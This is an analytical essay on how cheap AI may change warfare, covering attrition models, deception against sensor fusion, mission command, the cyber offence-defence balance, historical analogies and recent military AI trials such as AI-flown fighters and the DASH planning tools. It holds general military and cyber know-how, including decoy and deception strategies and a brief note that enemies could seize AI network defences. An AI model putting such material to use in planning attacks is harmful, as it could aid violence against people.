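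The outcome also depends on the plan. Suppose the square law holds but the 950 arrive in two waves of 475, because their bases are too small or their commanders want a reserve. The 300 beat the first wave, then the second, and still have about 200 aircraft. Splitting the larger force weakens it as much as halving the effectiveness of every aircraft in it. An air force that buys a swarm but sends it out in the usual small groups could lose to an enemy it would have beaten by attacking all at once with the same hardware and software.

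Having many small units also lets a force divide its strength more finely, an advantage that does not come from attrition. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies a game in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. A "mosaic" force has many small units, and a "monolithic" force has a few large ones. In an invented example with three battlefields, each side has a total strength of 12, and the side with more strength on a battlefield wins it. A force with three units of strength 4 might send one to each battlefield. An opponent with 12 units of strength 1 can then send 5, 5 and 2, and win two of the three.

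Grana and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as both forces grow, presumably because a force with many large units can also divide itself finely. But the advantage persists, however large the forces are, when units have several kinds of capability and the battlefields respond to them differently. They wanted more realistic versions of the game before drawing firm conclusions. That seems right, since the game doesn't give smaller units less range or endurance.

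### Hiding against finding

RAND's researchers disagree with the many people who expect cheap AI to favour the searching side, on the grounds that AI can examine every satellite picture, radar return and radio signal. One of their reasons is mathematical. Before an army can use reports from several sensors, it has to work out which reports describe the same object.

Matching reports from two sensors is manageable because standard methods quickly find the best way to pair them. With three or more sensors, the program has to evaluate whole combinations, because a pair that looks right may fit badly with every report from a third sensor. If three sensors each detect the same five vehicles, there are 14,400 ways to match the reports. Adding five decoys that each sensor also detects raises the number to about 13 trillion.

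Matching problems of this kind are "NP-hard", which means no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But this result concerns finding the best answer in the hardest cases, and tracking programs already find good answers in ordinary ones. Vehicles that are far apart or look different are easy to match. Decoys help when they are close to the real vehicles and resemble them, because they make an ordinary case more like the hardest ones.

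Missing information is a more serious limit than slow computation. Suppose an army has 10 missile launchers and 90 decoys, and they all look identical to every enemy sensor. Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time could only conclude that any given object has a 10 percent chance of being real, and would have to fire ten missiles, on average, for each launcher destroyed. Rogers's point about an enemy in the wrong uniform also rests on missing information.

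Using several kinds of sensor can make a convincing decoy much harder to build, though. A decoy that fools a camera may be too cold for an infrared sensor or reflect radar in the wrong way, and it may never move. If it has an independent 80 percent chance of fooling each of four sensors, it fools all four only 41 percent of the time. Earlier RAND research found that combining different kinds of sensor reduces the danger from "adversarial attacks", which are inputs designed to fool a recognition program. It concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. One reason was that hiders often have cheaper and more practical methods, so the conclusion is only partly good news for the finder.

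The RAND report proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, false radio traffic and the movement of real forces to confuse an enemy's analysts. The idea comes from Edward Geist, one of the report's seven researchers. Geist and Marjory Blumenthal had already argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that AI might help hiders at least as much as finders, when others were predicting that new sensors would leave "nowhere to hide". Karadeniz (2025), reviewing Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, considers these machines among its most inventive contributions. Because the book, article and report share an author, their agreement is weak evidence.

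According to ScienceBlog, the researchers see past deception as haphazard and often dependent on talented amateurs, and think AI could treat it as an optimisation problem and run it continuously. Before D-Day, the Allies invented whole armies to mislead Germany about where they would land, and they could check whether the deception was working because they read German ciphers and controlled Germany's spies in Britain. AI can only optimise an enemy's confusion if it can measure it. Otherwise, it may keep improving a trick that the enemy has already seen through.

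If the researchers are right, the skills in Biddle's modern system remain valuable, but an army would also need to be able to carry out large-scale deception.

### Central against local command

RAND thinks militaries will keep using "mission command", in which senior leaders set the aims and local units choose how to achieve them. It does not expect AI to replace this with one brilliant program at headquarters that directs everything, or with swarms that direct themselves.

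Mission command comes from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects to the common definition of mission command as decentralised execution, because execution is decentralised even in the Russian understanding of command. Under the paper's stricter definition, leaders centralise only the intent, and subordinates decide and act as independently as possible.

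RAND's explanation is that the main constraint on command is information. For example, a company can see that a bridge is down, while its headquarters knows that the reserves are going to another sector and that the company only has to hold for a day. Each needs the other's information to choose well, and making them both smarter would not supply it.

This explanation assumes that communications are poor. If every unit could immediately send everything it saw to headquarters, a capable program there could combine it all, and the case for local decisions would be much weaker. Enemies will try to disrupt those communications. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the American military to presume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. Cheap AI might also make mission command easier than it has ever been, because headquarters could give every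 unit a copy of its own planning program, and the copies would weigh information in the same way even though each had different information.

An article in War on the Rocks disputes RAND's premise more directly. It argues that judgement, rather than information, limits campaign planning, because the most important choices concern priorities and nobody can be sure what will cause what. It proposes that AI give commanders several competing ways to see the problem and leave the choice to them. This is a good objection if "intelligence" means processing reports. If machines also match the best human judgement, as RAND's assumption seems to imply, the remaining question is whose priorities they serve, and a government may want to decide that itself.

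CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* proposes a larger change to headquarters than RAND does. It argues that the American staff system, which follows a 200-year-old Napoleonic model, is too slow and that its big central staffs are too easy for China to attack. It recommends smaller staffs with AI agents that cut the time for some decisions from days to minutes. The two positions are compatible, since an army can shrink its headquarters and still let local units choose their methods.

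Mission command does have a drawback, which is easy to miss because RAND treats the contests separately. If deception gets easier, fast local decisions become riskier. The US Army War College's *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes an officer named Shevchenko who requests a strike after AI suggests that a ravine may contain an artillery staging point. The strike lands while analysts at headquarters are still working through the wider picture. The article presents this as a success because the officer received only the information needed at that moment. But an enemy who understood the program could build a convincing staging point in an empty ravine, and the analysts might be the only people with enough information to notice.

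### Cyber attack against cyber defence

The physical limits Rogers describes matter least in cyber conflict, because a program has no barrel to turn or fuel to carry. Skilled labour accounts for most of the cost of finding or repairing a software flaw. If intelligence makes up 95 percent of that cost and becomes free, the same budget would buy 20 times as much, compared with about 1.1 times for a crewed fighter. Wales's argument from price should therefore apply more directly to cyber conflict than to almost any other kind.

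Free intelligence helps both sides, so the bound doesn't show who gains. Today cyber attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND thinks AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws.

A simple calculation shows why that could work. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and an attacker has a chance *f* of finding each one before the defender does. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw with probability

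1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding each flaw (*f*), it is practically certain to find at least one of 1,000 flaws, but has just under a 10 percent chance of finding at least one of 10. Better AI also helps the attacker search, and if *f* rises to 10 percent, the chance of finding at least one of the 10 flaws rises to 65 percent. When *f* is small, the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on *f* times the number of flaws (*N*), so defenders gain only if AI reduces *N* by a larger factor than it raises *f*.

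Defenders have good reason to be hopeful about new software. They can run the best available search for flaws before release, and no later attacker can exploit the ones they repair. Software already in use is harder to protect, because somebody has to install each repair, and armed forces keep old computers in service for decades.

Evidence from 2026 concerns AI's present hacking ability more than this long-run balance. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

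That difference probably favours attackers for now. Defenders must find flaws before they can remove them, while exploiting flaws is most useful against systems whose owners have not yet installed a repair. Defenders do get some benefit from a working demonstration, which helps them decide which flaws to repair first. RAND's forecast could still be right, but supporting it would require evidence of a steep fall in the number of serious flaws in newly written software, which Epoch AI did not measure.

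How quickly defenders adapt also matters. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who sits on RAND's board, said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, that the American security establishment was unprepared because it adapted slowly and was biased towards the present. RAND's researchers add that the AI systems that guard a network are also targets, and that an enemy who takes one over may gain access to everything it protects.

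### Learning, logistics and politics

Lanchester's equations hold *α* and *β* fixed, but a losing side has a strong reason to change them. If the side with 300 aircraft learns to halve the effectiveness of the other side's 950, it wins with about 200 left. The other side may then restore that effectiveness with a software update. Over a long war, how quickly each side notices new problems and distributes fixes may matter more than either side's starting numbers.

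The equations also assume that every aircraft reaches the fight and has unlimited ammunition. The larger force in the example needs at least 900 aircraft to match the smaller one, so it loses if all 300 opposing aircraft arrive and more than about 50 of its own 950 do not. Limited ammunition, by contrast, hurts the smaller force. If each of its 300 aircraft carries six missiles, it has 1,800 shots, and more than half must hit to destroy all 950 opposing aircraft. A linear-law victory for the better aircraft therefore looks less secure when its missiles can run out.

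Real forces seldom fight to the last aircraft, either. Governments decide what losses they will accept and what would count as winning, and 304 surviving aircraft do not by themselves make an enemy give up. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* similarly argues that leading the AI race does not guarantee a country a military benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would lead to the result it wants.

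*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* raises the possibility that AI, or some hidden factor behind both AI and war, will alter the political context of war. The main worry would then be how societies behave in unfamiliar conditions, more than how machines behave in the kinds of war we already know. Rogers's remark about "the concept of military conflict itself" concerns this kind of change. An attrition model cannot test the idea, because the modeller must assume from the start who is fighting and that they will fight at all.

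## Historical cases: tanks, aircraft carriers, electricity and precision weapons

A combat model depends on assumptions about how well each side fights, whereas historians can study what armed forces did with a new weapon. The cleanest test compares the results of two forces with similar technology but different doctrine. If one did much better, the technology they shared cannot explain the difference, and doctrine becomes a plausible cause.

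In the invented example of complementarity, this test compares new technology under new doctrine (180) with new technology under old doctrine (110). Both forces have the technology, so the test can show what doctrine adds to tanks but not what tanks themselves add. The test also requires the two forces to match in everything else, which real forces never do.

### Tanks in France, 1940

In May 1940 Germany had about 2,400 tanks in the west, and France alone had more than 3,000 to oppose them. Over half of the German tanks were light models that carried only machine guns or a 20-millimetre cannon. France's heavy Char B1 had armour up to 60 millimetres thick, which the standard German anti-tank gun could rarely penetrate.

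The Germans did have better radios and turrets. Nearly all their tanks had a radio, while many French tanks had none. In most French tanks the commander was alone in the turret and had to load, aim and fire the gun as well as decide where to go. The newer German tanks put three men in the turret. These hardware differences came partly from doctrine, because an army that expects its tanks to keep pace with infantry on a fixed timetable has little reason to pay for radios.

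French officers taught the "methodical battle", in which headquarters planned each step in detail and troops halted at set lines while the artillery caught up. France had some armoured divisions but spread many of its tanks among the infantry. Germany concentrated its tanks in ten panzer divisions, each with its own motorised infantry, engineers and artillery, and expected officers to exploit an opening without waiting for orders. CSET treats separating tank units from soldiers on foot as the organisational part of this revolution.

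German troops crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel coast a week later, trapping the best Allied armies in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

Historians disagree about why France fell in 1940. Robert Doughty, in *The Seeds of Disaster* (1985), put much of the blame on French doctrine. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory* (2000), stressed intelligence and planning. French commanders sent their best mobile troops into Belgium and the Netherlands and missed the signs that the main attack would come through the Ardennes forest. If May is right, the same French army might have held with a strong reserve behind Sedan. Air power also mattered. At Sedan, German infantry and engineers crossed the Meuse in small boats after hours of heavy bombing, and the tanks followed later.

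Karl-Heinz Frieser argued in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that Germany had no settled doctrine of lightning war in 1940. In his account, a few commanders, above all Heinz Guderian, pushed forward while their superiors kept trying to stop them, and people described the result as a doctrine afterwards. If he is right, 1940 is weak evidence for designing a new way of fighting in advance, although it still supports letting officers improvise.

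The French response is the best evidence for the importance of doctrine. French commanders near Sedan knew on the evening of 13 May that the Germans were across the river, but their counterattack began only the next morning, when German tanks were crossing too. The French doctrine of methodical battle would produce this kind of delay, and better tanks would not have shortened it.

### Aircraft carriers in the Pacific

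Much of the best evidence on carrier doctrine comes from one ship, the experimental carrier *Langley*. When Captain Joseph Reeves took charge of the US battle fleet's aircraft in 1925, *Langley* operated about 14 planes. After each landing, the crew lowered the plane to the hangar before the next one came in. Reeves had the crew park planes at the front of the deck instead, behind a barrier of cables, so that others could land in quick succession. Within a few years *Langley* was operating as many as 42 planes. The hull and engines had not changed, so most of the gain came from the cable barrier and a great deal of practice.

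CSET says that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, and that the United States gained a decisive advantage from the way it used them. But at the start of the war, Japan was arguably ahead in using carriers. It massed six to attack Pearl Harbor in December 1941, while the Americans usually operated theirs separately.

At Midway in June 1942, three American carriers met four Japanese ones, sank all four and lost one. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* attributes the victory to intelligence, scouting, persistence and "sheer luck". A group of American dive bombers was about to turn home when its pilots noticed the wake of a destroyer returning to the Japanese fleet. They followed the destroyer, arrived while the Japanese were refuelling their aircraft, and crippled two carriers. Planes from another American carrier hit a third Japanese carrier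 within minutes. A slightly different search might have reversed the result without any change in either side's doctrine.

After Midway, shipbuilding gave the United States a more lasting advantage. By 1943, American construction had far outpaced Japan's, which according to the Hoover Institution arguably made Allied victory inevitable. The United States commissioned 17 large *Essex*-class carriers before Japan surrendered.

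Methods still mattered. The US Navy sent experienced pilots home to train new ones, while Japan kept its best pilots in combat until most of them were dead. American ships also learned to use radar to direct their fighters. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, American pilots and gunners destroyed several hundred Japanese aircraft while losing few of their own. But the Americans had 15 carriers to Japan's nine, along with better aircraft, radar and training, so the battle can't show how much doctrine contributed. CSET's explanation is too simple because, although doctrine strongly affected what one carrier could achieve, industry determined how many each navy had.

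### Electricity and the slow route through industry

Tanks and carriers are narrow technologies compared with AI. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe of the AI company DeepMind use electricity as a closer parallel. They argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces through a "general-purpose military transformation". Its effects are broad and slow to arrive, and many reach the armed forces indirectly, through more productive industry.

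The evidence that electricity affected warfare broadly is strong. Armed forces used it for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns, rather than for the spectacular weapons, such as destructive rays, that people expected in the 1890s. In 1911 a magazine predicted that guns and explosives would be obsolete by 1950. Electrical instruments instead let a battleship aim all its heavy guns from one central position. Radio also created a new contest over signals. Russian operators jammed Japanese signals in 1904, and in the First World War the British tracked German submarines by their transmissions.

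Wales's intelligent machine gun resembles the electric rays because he looked for a general technology's effect in a single dramatic weapon. His claim that cheap intelligence would be useful "all the way up the chain" fits the history of electricity much better.

The evidence for slowness is a set of dates, which the study's draft, Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, sets out for two applications:

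| Application | Introduced | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900 | 1904–05 | 1914 |
| Radio in air forces | 1916–18 | First World War | 1938 |
| Electric firing of guns in navies | Early 1870s | First World War | 1914 |
| Electric firing of guns in armies | 1950s | 1960s | 1960s |

The last row is weak evidence because it concerns the minigun, an electrically powered machine gun, and armies had used electricity for telephones and searchlights long before. The dates for radio and the explanation for one delay are more convincing. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers at sea resisted it because orders from shore threatened their authority on board.

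Industry is the hardest of the three features to measure. Electric motors made mass production easier, and American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, which Ding and Dafoe say was more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had more workers and more oil, and its factories weren't being bombed. The study doesn't estimate electricity's share of the result. Better evidence comes from the First World War, when the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres so that war production would have enough. This suggests that electricity was a bottleneck there.

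### Who gained from electricity

Michael Horowitz and the political scientist Daniel Drezner have suggested that weaker armed forces might catch up quickly if every country can buy a commercial technology. Ding and Dafoe argue that this may not happen, because an armed force needs a civilian industry that can supply engineers, parts and repairs for hundreds of uses. Before the First World War, a US Army electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also built its coastal forts around direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current, and it eventually had to accept the civilian standard because separate systems cost too much to maintain.

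Their main test compares Britain with Russia. Russia's armed forces worked hard to electrify, training scientists and subsidising companies. Their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company and depended on imported parts, which the war cut off. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. Russian operators also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. Russia lost the battle, and the Germans took about 100,000 prisoners.

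Because Russia was poorer than Britain overall, Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarines, a technology of the same period that did not depend on a broad industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign boats. In the Baltic, Russian submarines of one class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines there sank 15 in all. Russia lagged Britain less in submarines than in electrification, so Ding and Dafoe conclude that poverty or a backward military culture can't fully explain its failure with electricity.

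The design is clever, but the submarine is a poor control. Britain sent only a few boats to the Baltic, so the number of sinkings isn't a fair basis for comparing the two navies. Submarines also used electric motors, and according to the 2021 draft, Russia's reliance on German engines for its boats became a serious weakness once war broke out. The comparison supports the view that civilian industry mattered, but it doesn't rule out general underdevelopment as an explanation.

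For AI, the theory predicts that communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support will matter more than autonomous weapons, and that part of the gain will come from factories. It also predicts that countries with many competent AI engineers will benefit more than countries with a few exceptional ones. If AI takes as long as electricity did, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

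The date deserves much less confidence than the rest. It is based on one technology, and the 2021 draft cites evidence that the wait for gains from general-purpose technologies has been getting shorter. Unlike electrical machinery, current AI can also help develop its own applications, by writing some of the software that its military users need. AI had already changed battlefields by 2026, but that doesn't refute the forecast, which is about when AI will have spread through whole armed forces.

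### Precision weapons and the 1991 Gulf War

Electricity's effects took decades to appear, but in 1991 many people thought they saw a military revolution happen in six weeks. After Iraq occupied Kuwait, an American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for 38 days and then defeated them on the ground in about 100 hours. Roughly 150 Americans died in battle.

William Perry, who directed Pentagon research in the late 1970s, argued that year that sensors, stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons had given the United States a revolutionary advantage. The idea spread widely. CSET says the war encouraged analysts to expect technology to make combat more precise and much less confusing.

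However, guided weapons made up only about 8 percent of the munitions that coalition aircraft used, and some early claims about their accuracy were too high. The Pentagon reported that 80 percent of the F-117 stealth aircraft's bombs hit their targets, but GAO later put the figure between 41 and 60 percent. That is still far better than unguided bombs could do against a small target, so the correction weakens the technological case but doesn't refute it.

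Stephen Biddle, whose theory stresses skill in using forces, offered another explanation in a 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*. He noted that many Iraqi Republican Guard units survived the bombing and tried to fight, but made serious mistakes. They often failed to post sentries far enough forward to warn of an attack. They also piled loose sand in front of their tanks instead of digging the tanks properly into the ground. The sand showed American gunners where to aim and could not stop their shells.

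Biddle argued that American technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. American tanks had thermal sights, which detect heat and work through darkness and blowing sand. These sights were very effective against tanks in the open whose crews had no warning, but would have been much less useful against tanks that showed only their turrets and whose crews knew the enemy was coming. In computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply when Biddle corrected the Iraqi mistakes or took away key American technology. The simulations depend on assumed detection and hit rates, so their exact numbers matter less than the pattern.

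In the 1991 Gulf War, many US Marines fought in older M60 tanks without thermal sights and still lost few men, which is hard to explain by technology alone. But they mostly faced weaker Iraqi divisions, so their low losses are not a fair test of how much the sights mattered.

Biddle's explanation seems better than a purely technological one because it accounts for the mistakes as well as the equipment. It also matters for the argument about cheap AI, because the value of a new technology depends on the enemy's skill as well as the user's, and we can't predict that from price trends. An army that tests AI only against careless opponents will probably expect too much of it.

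### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The US government had already tried to buy machine intelligence for war. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, proposed computers that could see, understand speech, reason and plan. It described a radar that its designers had expected to follow any aircraft. When an enemy sent planes in groups of four that suddenly split up, the radar jittered around the middle of each group until it lost all the planes. Programmers at home took several days to write a fix and get it to the radars in the field. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises on the spot.

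The plan put the cost at about $600 million for the first five years. DARPA had spent just over $1 billion by the time the program ended in 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding.

DARPA tried to develop all the complements together. Better chips would make faster computers possible, which would run better AI software, and military projects would use the results. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to build general technology and see what it made possible, but Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, wanted specific military products that would persuade Congress to pay and force researchers to deliver. The plan adopted both views and set three demonstration projects.

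The Autonomous Land Vehicle was a large eight-wheeled machine designed to drive itself. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, slower than a person walks, and used its vision system for 870 metres. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. But it made errors when the road had shadows, dirt or patches of new asphalt, and a program that worked on level ground could fail on a hill. DARPA cancelled the project when it was still far from producing a useful military vehicle, although the National Academies' *Historical Perspective* credits it with a major advance in autonomous outdoor driving.

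The Pilot's Associate was supposed to help a fighter pilot plan missions, assess threats and watch for faults. It combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The project produced some useful components before DARPA cancelled it too.

The navy's Battle Management project did much better. Programmers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's operations centre in Hawaii and fed it the same data headquarters received. Experienced officers tried each version and told the programmers what to change. Roland and Shiman report that the navy got two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. They also repeat a claim that DART, a logistics program added later, contributed enough in the Gulf War to justify everything the initiative had spent on AI.

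### Computing, software or demand?

The programme certainly lacked computing power at the start. The vehicle's planners thought its vision system would need a computer that could run 10 to 100 billion instructions per second on less than a kilowatt. Computers in 1983 ran 30 to 40 million per second, which was too slow by a factor of at least 250. According to an article in War on the Rocks, computing power was "clearly" the key limit on AI when the programme began.

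Roland and Shiman put more weight on software and on joining the parts. DARPA's money helped produce much faster parallel computers, but researchers found them very hard to program. Nobody found a vision method that worked reliably as the light changed, or a way to combine the abilities of expert systems in one general program. The schedule made matters worse. Martin Marietta, which built the vehicle, got its contract in August 1984, but some of the researchers who were to improve its vision did not sign theirs until 1986. Frequent public demonstrations then pushed the company towards shortcuts, such as a program that assumed the road was flat.

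Weak military demand was probably not the main problem. The air force and navy were both actively involved, though budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 did some harm. The navy mostly contributed by defining a task that existing software could handle and by continuing to test the results.

Software failed most visibly, but it failed partly because computers weren't powerful enough. At 40 million operations per second, training a modern vision program such as ResNet-50 would have taken more than 2,000 years. This supports Wales's assumption that intelligence follows computing, but with a long delay. It also supports Rogers, because advances in separate components produced little of military value until somebody made them work together.

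### A small and selective sample

Winners and losers in these cases differed in weapons, doctrine, numbers, planning, luck and their enemies' mistakes, and no statistical method can separate six causes with a handful of wars. Evidence from within a case, such as the slow counterattack at Sedan or the parked planes on *Langley*, is more useful than a list of victories.

The choice of cases makes the problem worse. Analysts choose German tanks and American carriers because they already know that those forces won, and they give less attention to armies that reorganised around a disappointing weapon. They can also overlook important successes that don't look like weapons. The 2021 draft notes that a systematic review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, did not mention electricity. The Strategic Computing Initiative is a useful case partly because it disappointed, but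 DARPA's directors left it out when they listed the agency's achievements for Congress, and few people outside the field remember it.

AI also differs from every technology in these cases because it can reason about its own use. It can propose tactics, write software and help train the people who will work with it, so doctrine might catch up with the technology faster than in the past. It would help less where officers resist changes that threaten their authority. American naval officers resisted radio because it let people ashore give them orders, and officers may likewise resist software that recommends abolishing their headquarters.

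## Trials and exercises: what AI does in controlled military tests

An armed force can run a trial twice and change one thing, which historians cannot do with the fall of France. Most military trials of AI add the software and keep the old procedure. In the invented example of complementarity, they would compare 110 with 100 but never test the combination of new software and new procedure that produces 180. Rogers's main point was that much else would change along with the machines, so the most relevant trials also let people work differently. These trials are rare and have produced less data than the others.

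### Rifle sights that time the shot

The product closest to the gun Wales imagined is SMASH, a rifle sight from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. Its software finds a target in the camera's picture and draws a box around it. The soldier locks on with a switch near the front of the rifle, and according to Janes (2022) the weapon then fires only when the sight is lined up to hit. The software also allows for the target's movement, which is hard to judge by eye. A drone crossing at 15 metres per second, 150 metres away, moves nearly three metres while the bullet is in the air.

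A Pentagon office for defence against small drones selected the sight in June 2020, and in October 2023 a company executive told Janes that US sales were "in the hundreds". The US Army later awarded larger contracts, one worth $13 million (ASDNews, *SMARTSHOOTER Awarded a $13M US Army Contract for SMASH 2000L*, 2025) and another worth about $10.7 million (EDR Magazine, *Smart Shooter receives follow-on U.S. Army award for SMASH 2000LE*, 2026). The Marines use similar sights, according to Task & Purpose (2026). Britain's Ministry of Defence announced in 2023 that it was buying 225 sights for £4.6 million, or about £20,000 each. That is far more than a rifle costs, so Wales's gun is still expensive even though computing is cheap.

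It is harder to find out how well the sight works, because few hit rates have been published. *Fire Control-Enabled Rifle Sight Tested by US Army* (Ball, 2020) describes live-fire tests at Aberdeen Proving Ground, paid for by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, in which the army fired thousands of rounds and recorded comparative data. The "unmatched accuracy" that ASDNews mentions is a sales claim. The repeat orders are somewhat better evidence, because the army had its own test data when it placed them.

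Part of Rogers's objection about recoil does not apply to SMASH, because the sight tracks the target before the shot and the recoil of a single round comes too late to spoil the aim. But sales of a rifle sight are not evidence about weapons that fire long bursts.

Because the soldier chooses the target, the sight does not have to tell friend from enemy, which Wales's gun would have had to do. American forces have bought SMASH mainly to shoot at drones, which stand out against the sky and cannot be mistaken for civilians. Soldiers still need to know whose drone it is.

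In these tests, soldiers use new equipment but still aim a rifle and pull the trigger as before. More interestingly, ordinary infantry could take over some of the work of specialist air-defence units, though tests on a firing range can't show whether that would be a good idea.

### AI pilots

DARPA held a contest in August 2020 in which programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16s. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which American pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision. The result was good evidence that software could handle an aircraft in a dogfight, but much weaker evidence that it would win a real one.

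The next tests used the X-62A, a modified F-16. Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted them, reports that the team progressed from installing AI agents to a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in less than a year, making over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights. DARPA dates the combat tests to 2023 and 2024. A human pilot in a similar aircraft provided a good comparison, but The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the air force would not say who won. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said that focusing on the dogfighting missed the point. The main aim seems to have been learning to fly this kind of software safely.

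AI programs now routinely fly mock dogfights, and the next task is combat beyond visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In this kind of combat, a pilot has to manage sensors and missiles against an opponent too far away to see. Sweden tested AI at this in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Its defence procurement agency funded the programme, Breaking Defense reported, and the German company Helsing supplied the AI, Centaur. It flew a Gripen E fighter and told the pilot when to fire at a crewed Gripen D, according to European Security & Defence (2025). The third flight varied the speeds, angles and starting positions, according to Airframer. In November 2026 Saab, which makes the Gripen, announced flights with its own agents, which had trained for millions of simulated hours. The announcement, in Halldale's *AI Agent Flies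 Fighter in Combat Trials*, gives no score against human pilots.

American tests have moved closer to ordinary aircraft and real sensors. In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights of a standard F-16 with a kit that lets the pilot hand control to an AI agent with a switch. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which should make it easier to fit to other jets. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), published in August, reports that an AI-controlled X-62A intercepted a live T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. An infrared sensor on the X-62A located the T-38, whereas earlier tests had used simulated target data.

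That is useful progress, but 27 interceptions are a small sample. Even if the agent made 27 attempts and succeeded every time, its true failure rate could still be about 10 percent. No human pilots flew the same interceptions for comparison, and a T-38 on a test range is an easier target than an enemy who jams, hides and shoots back. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the DARPA programme, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and whether people could trust it.

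The tests above put software into the pilot's existing job, but some newer ones change that job. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes a pilot who gave high-level orders to an uncrewed jet and left the flying to it. In November, two or more such aircraft used Shield AI's software to fly in formation and carry out long-range air-combat tactics for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The air force also planned a large exercise, Emerald Flag, to test how its uncrewed jets work with crewed aircraft (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). By December, four of the jets were in their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet*.

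These flights are relevant to Rogers's point because a pilot who directs several aircraft needs different tactics and training from one who flies a single jet. A fair test would set a mixed formation against crewed aircraft of the same total cost and let both sides choose their tactics. So far, public evidence shows that mixed formations can fly, but it does not establish how much better they fight than crewed aircraft alone.

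Moravec's point about copying also applies to pilots. In an Air University article, Brown et al. expect copying to turn pilots' long and costly training into "a copy-and-paste operation". Copying spreads weaknesses too, so an enemy who learns to fool one aircraft may be able to fool the whole fleet until somebody changes the software.

### The DASH planning experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures on using AI for planning than for flying. In its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams build a tool for one step of running an air battle, and military staff try it in simulated combat in Las Vegas. The first of three experiments in 2025, held in April, tested whether software could help air battle managers decide faster and better, according to AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming*. A follow-up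 called MASH joined three steps in May 2026.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Battle-management decisions | Baseline | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan across air, sea, space and cyber | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans workable | Under a minute, 97% workable with the best tool |
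| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

The DASH-1 and DASH-2 rows come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the DASH-3 row from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and the last row from DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The MASH figure comes from one captain, who compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier, so a week of practice may explain part of the gain. The air force was still analysing its data.

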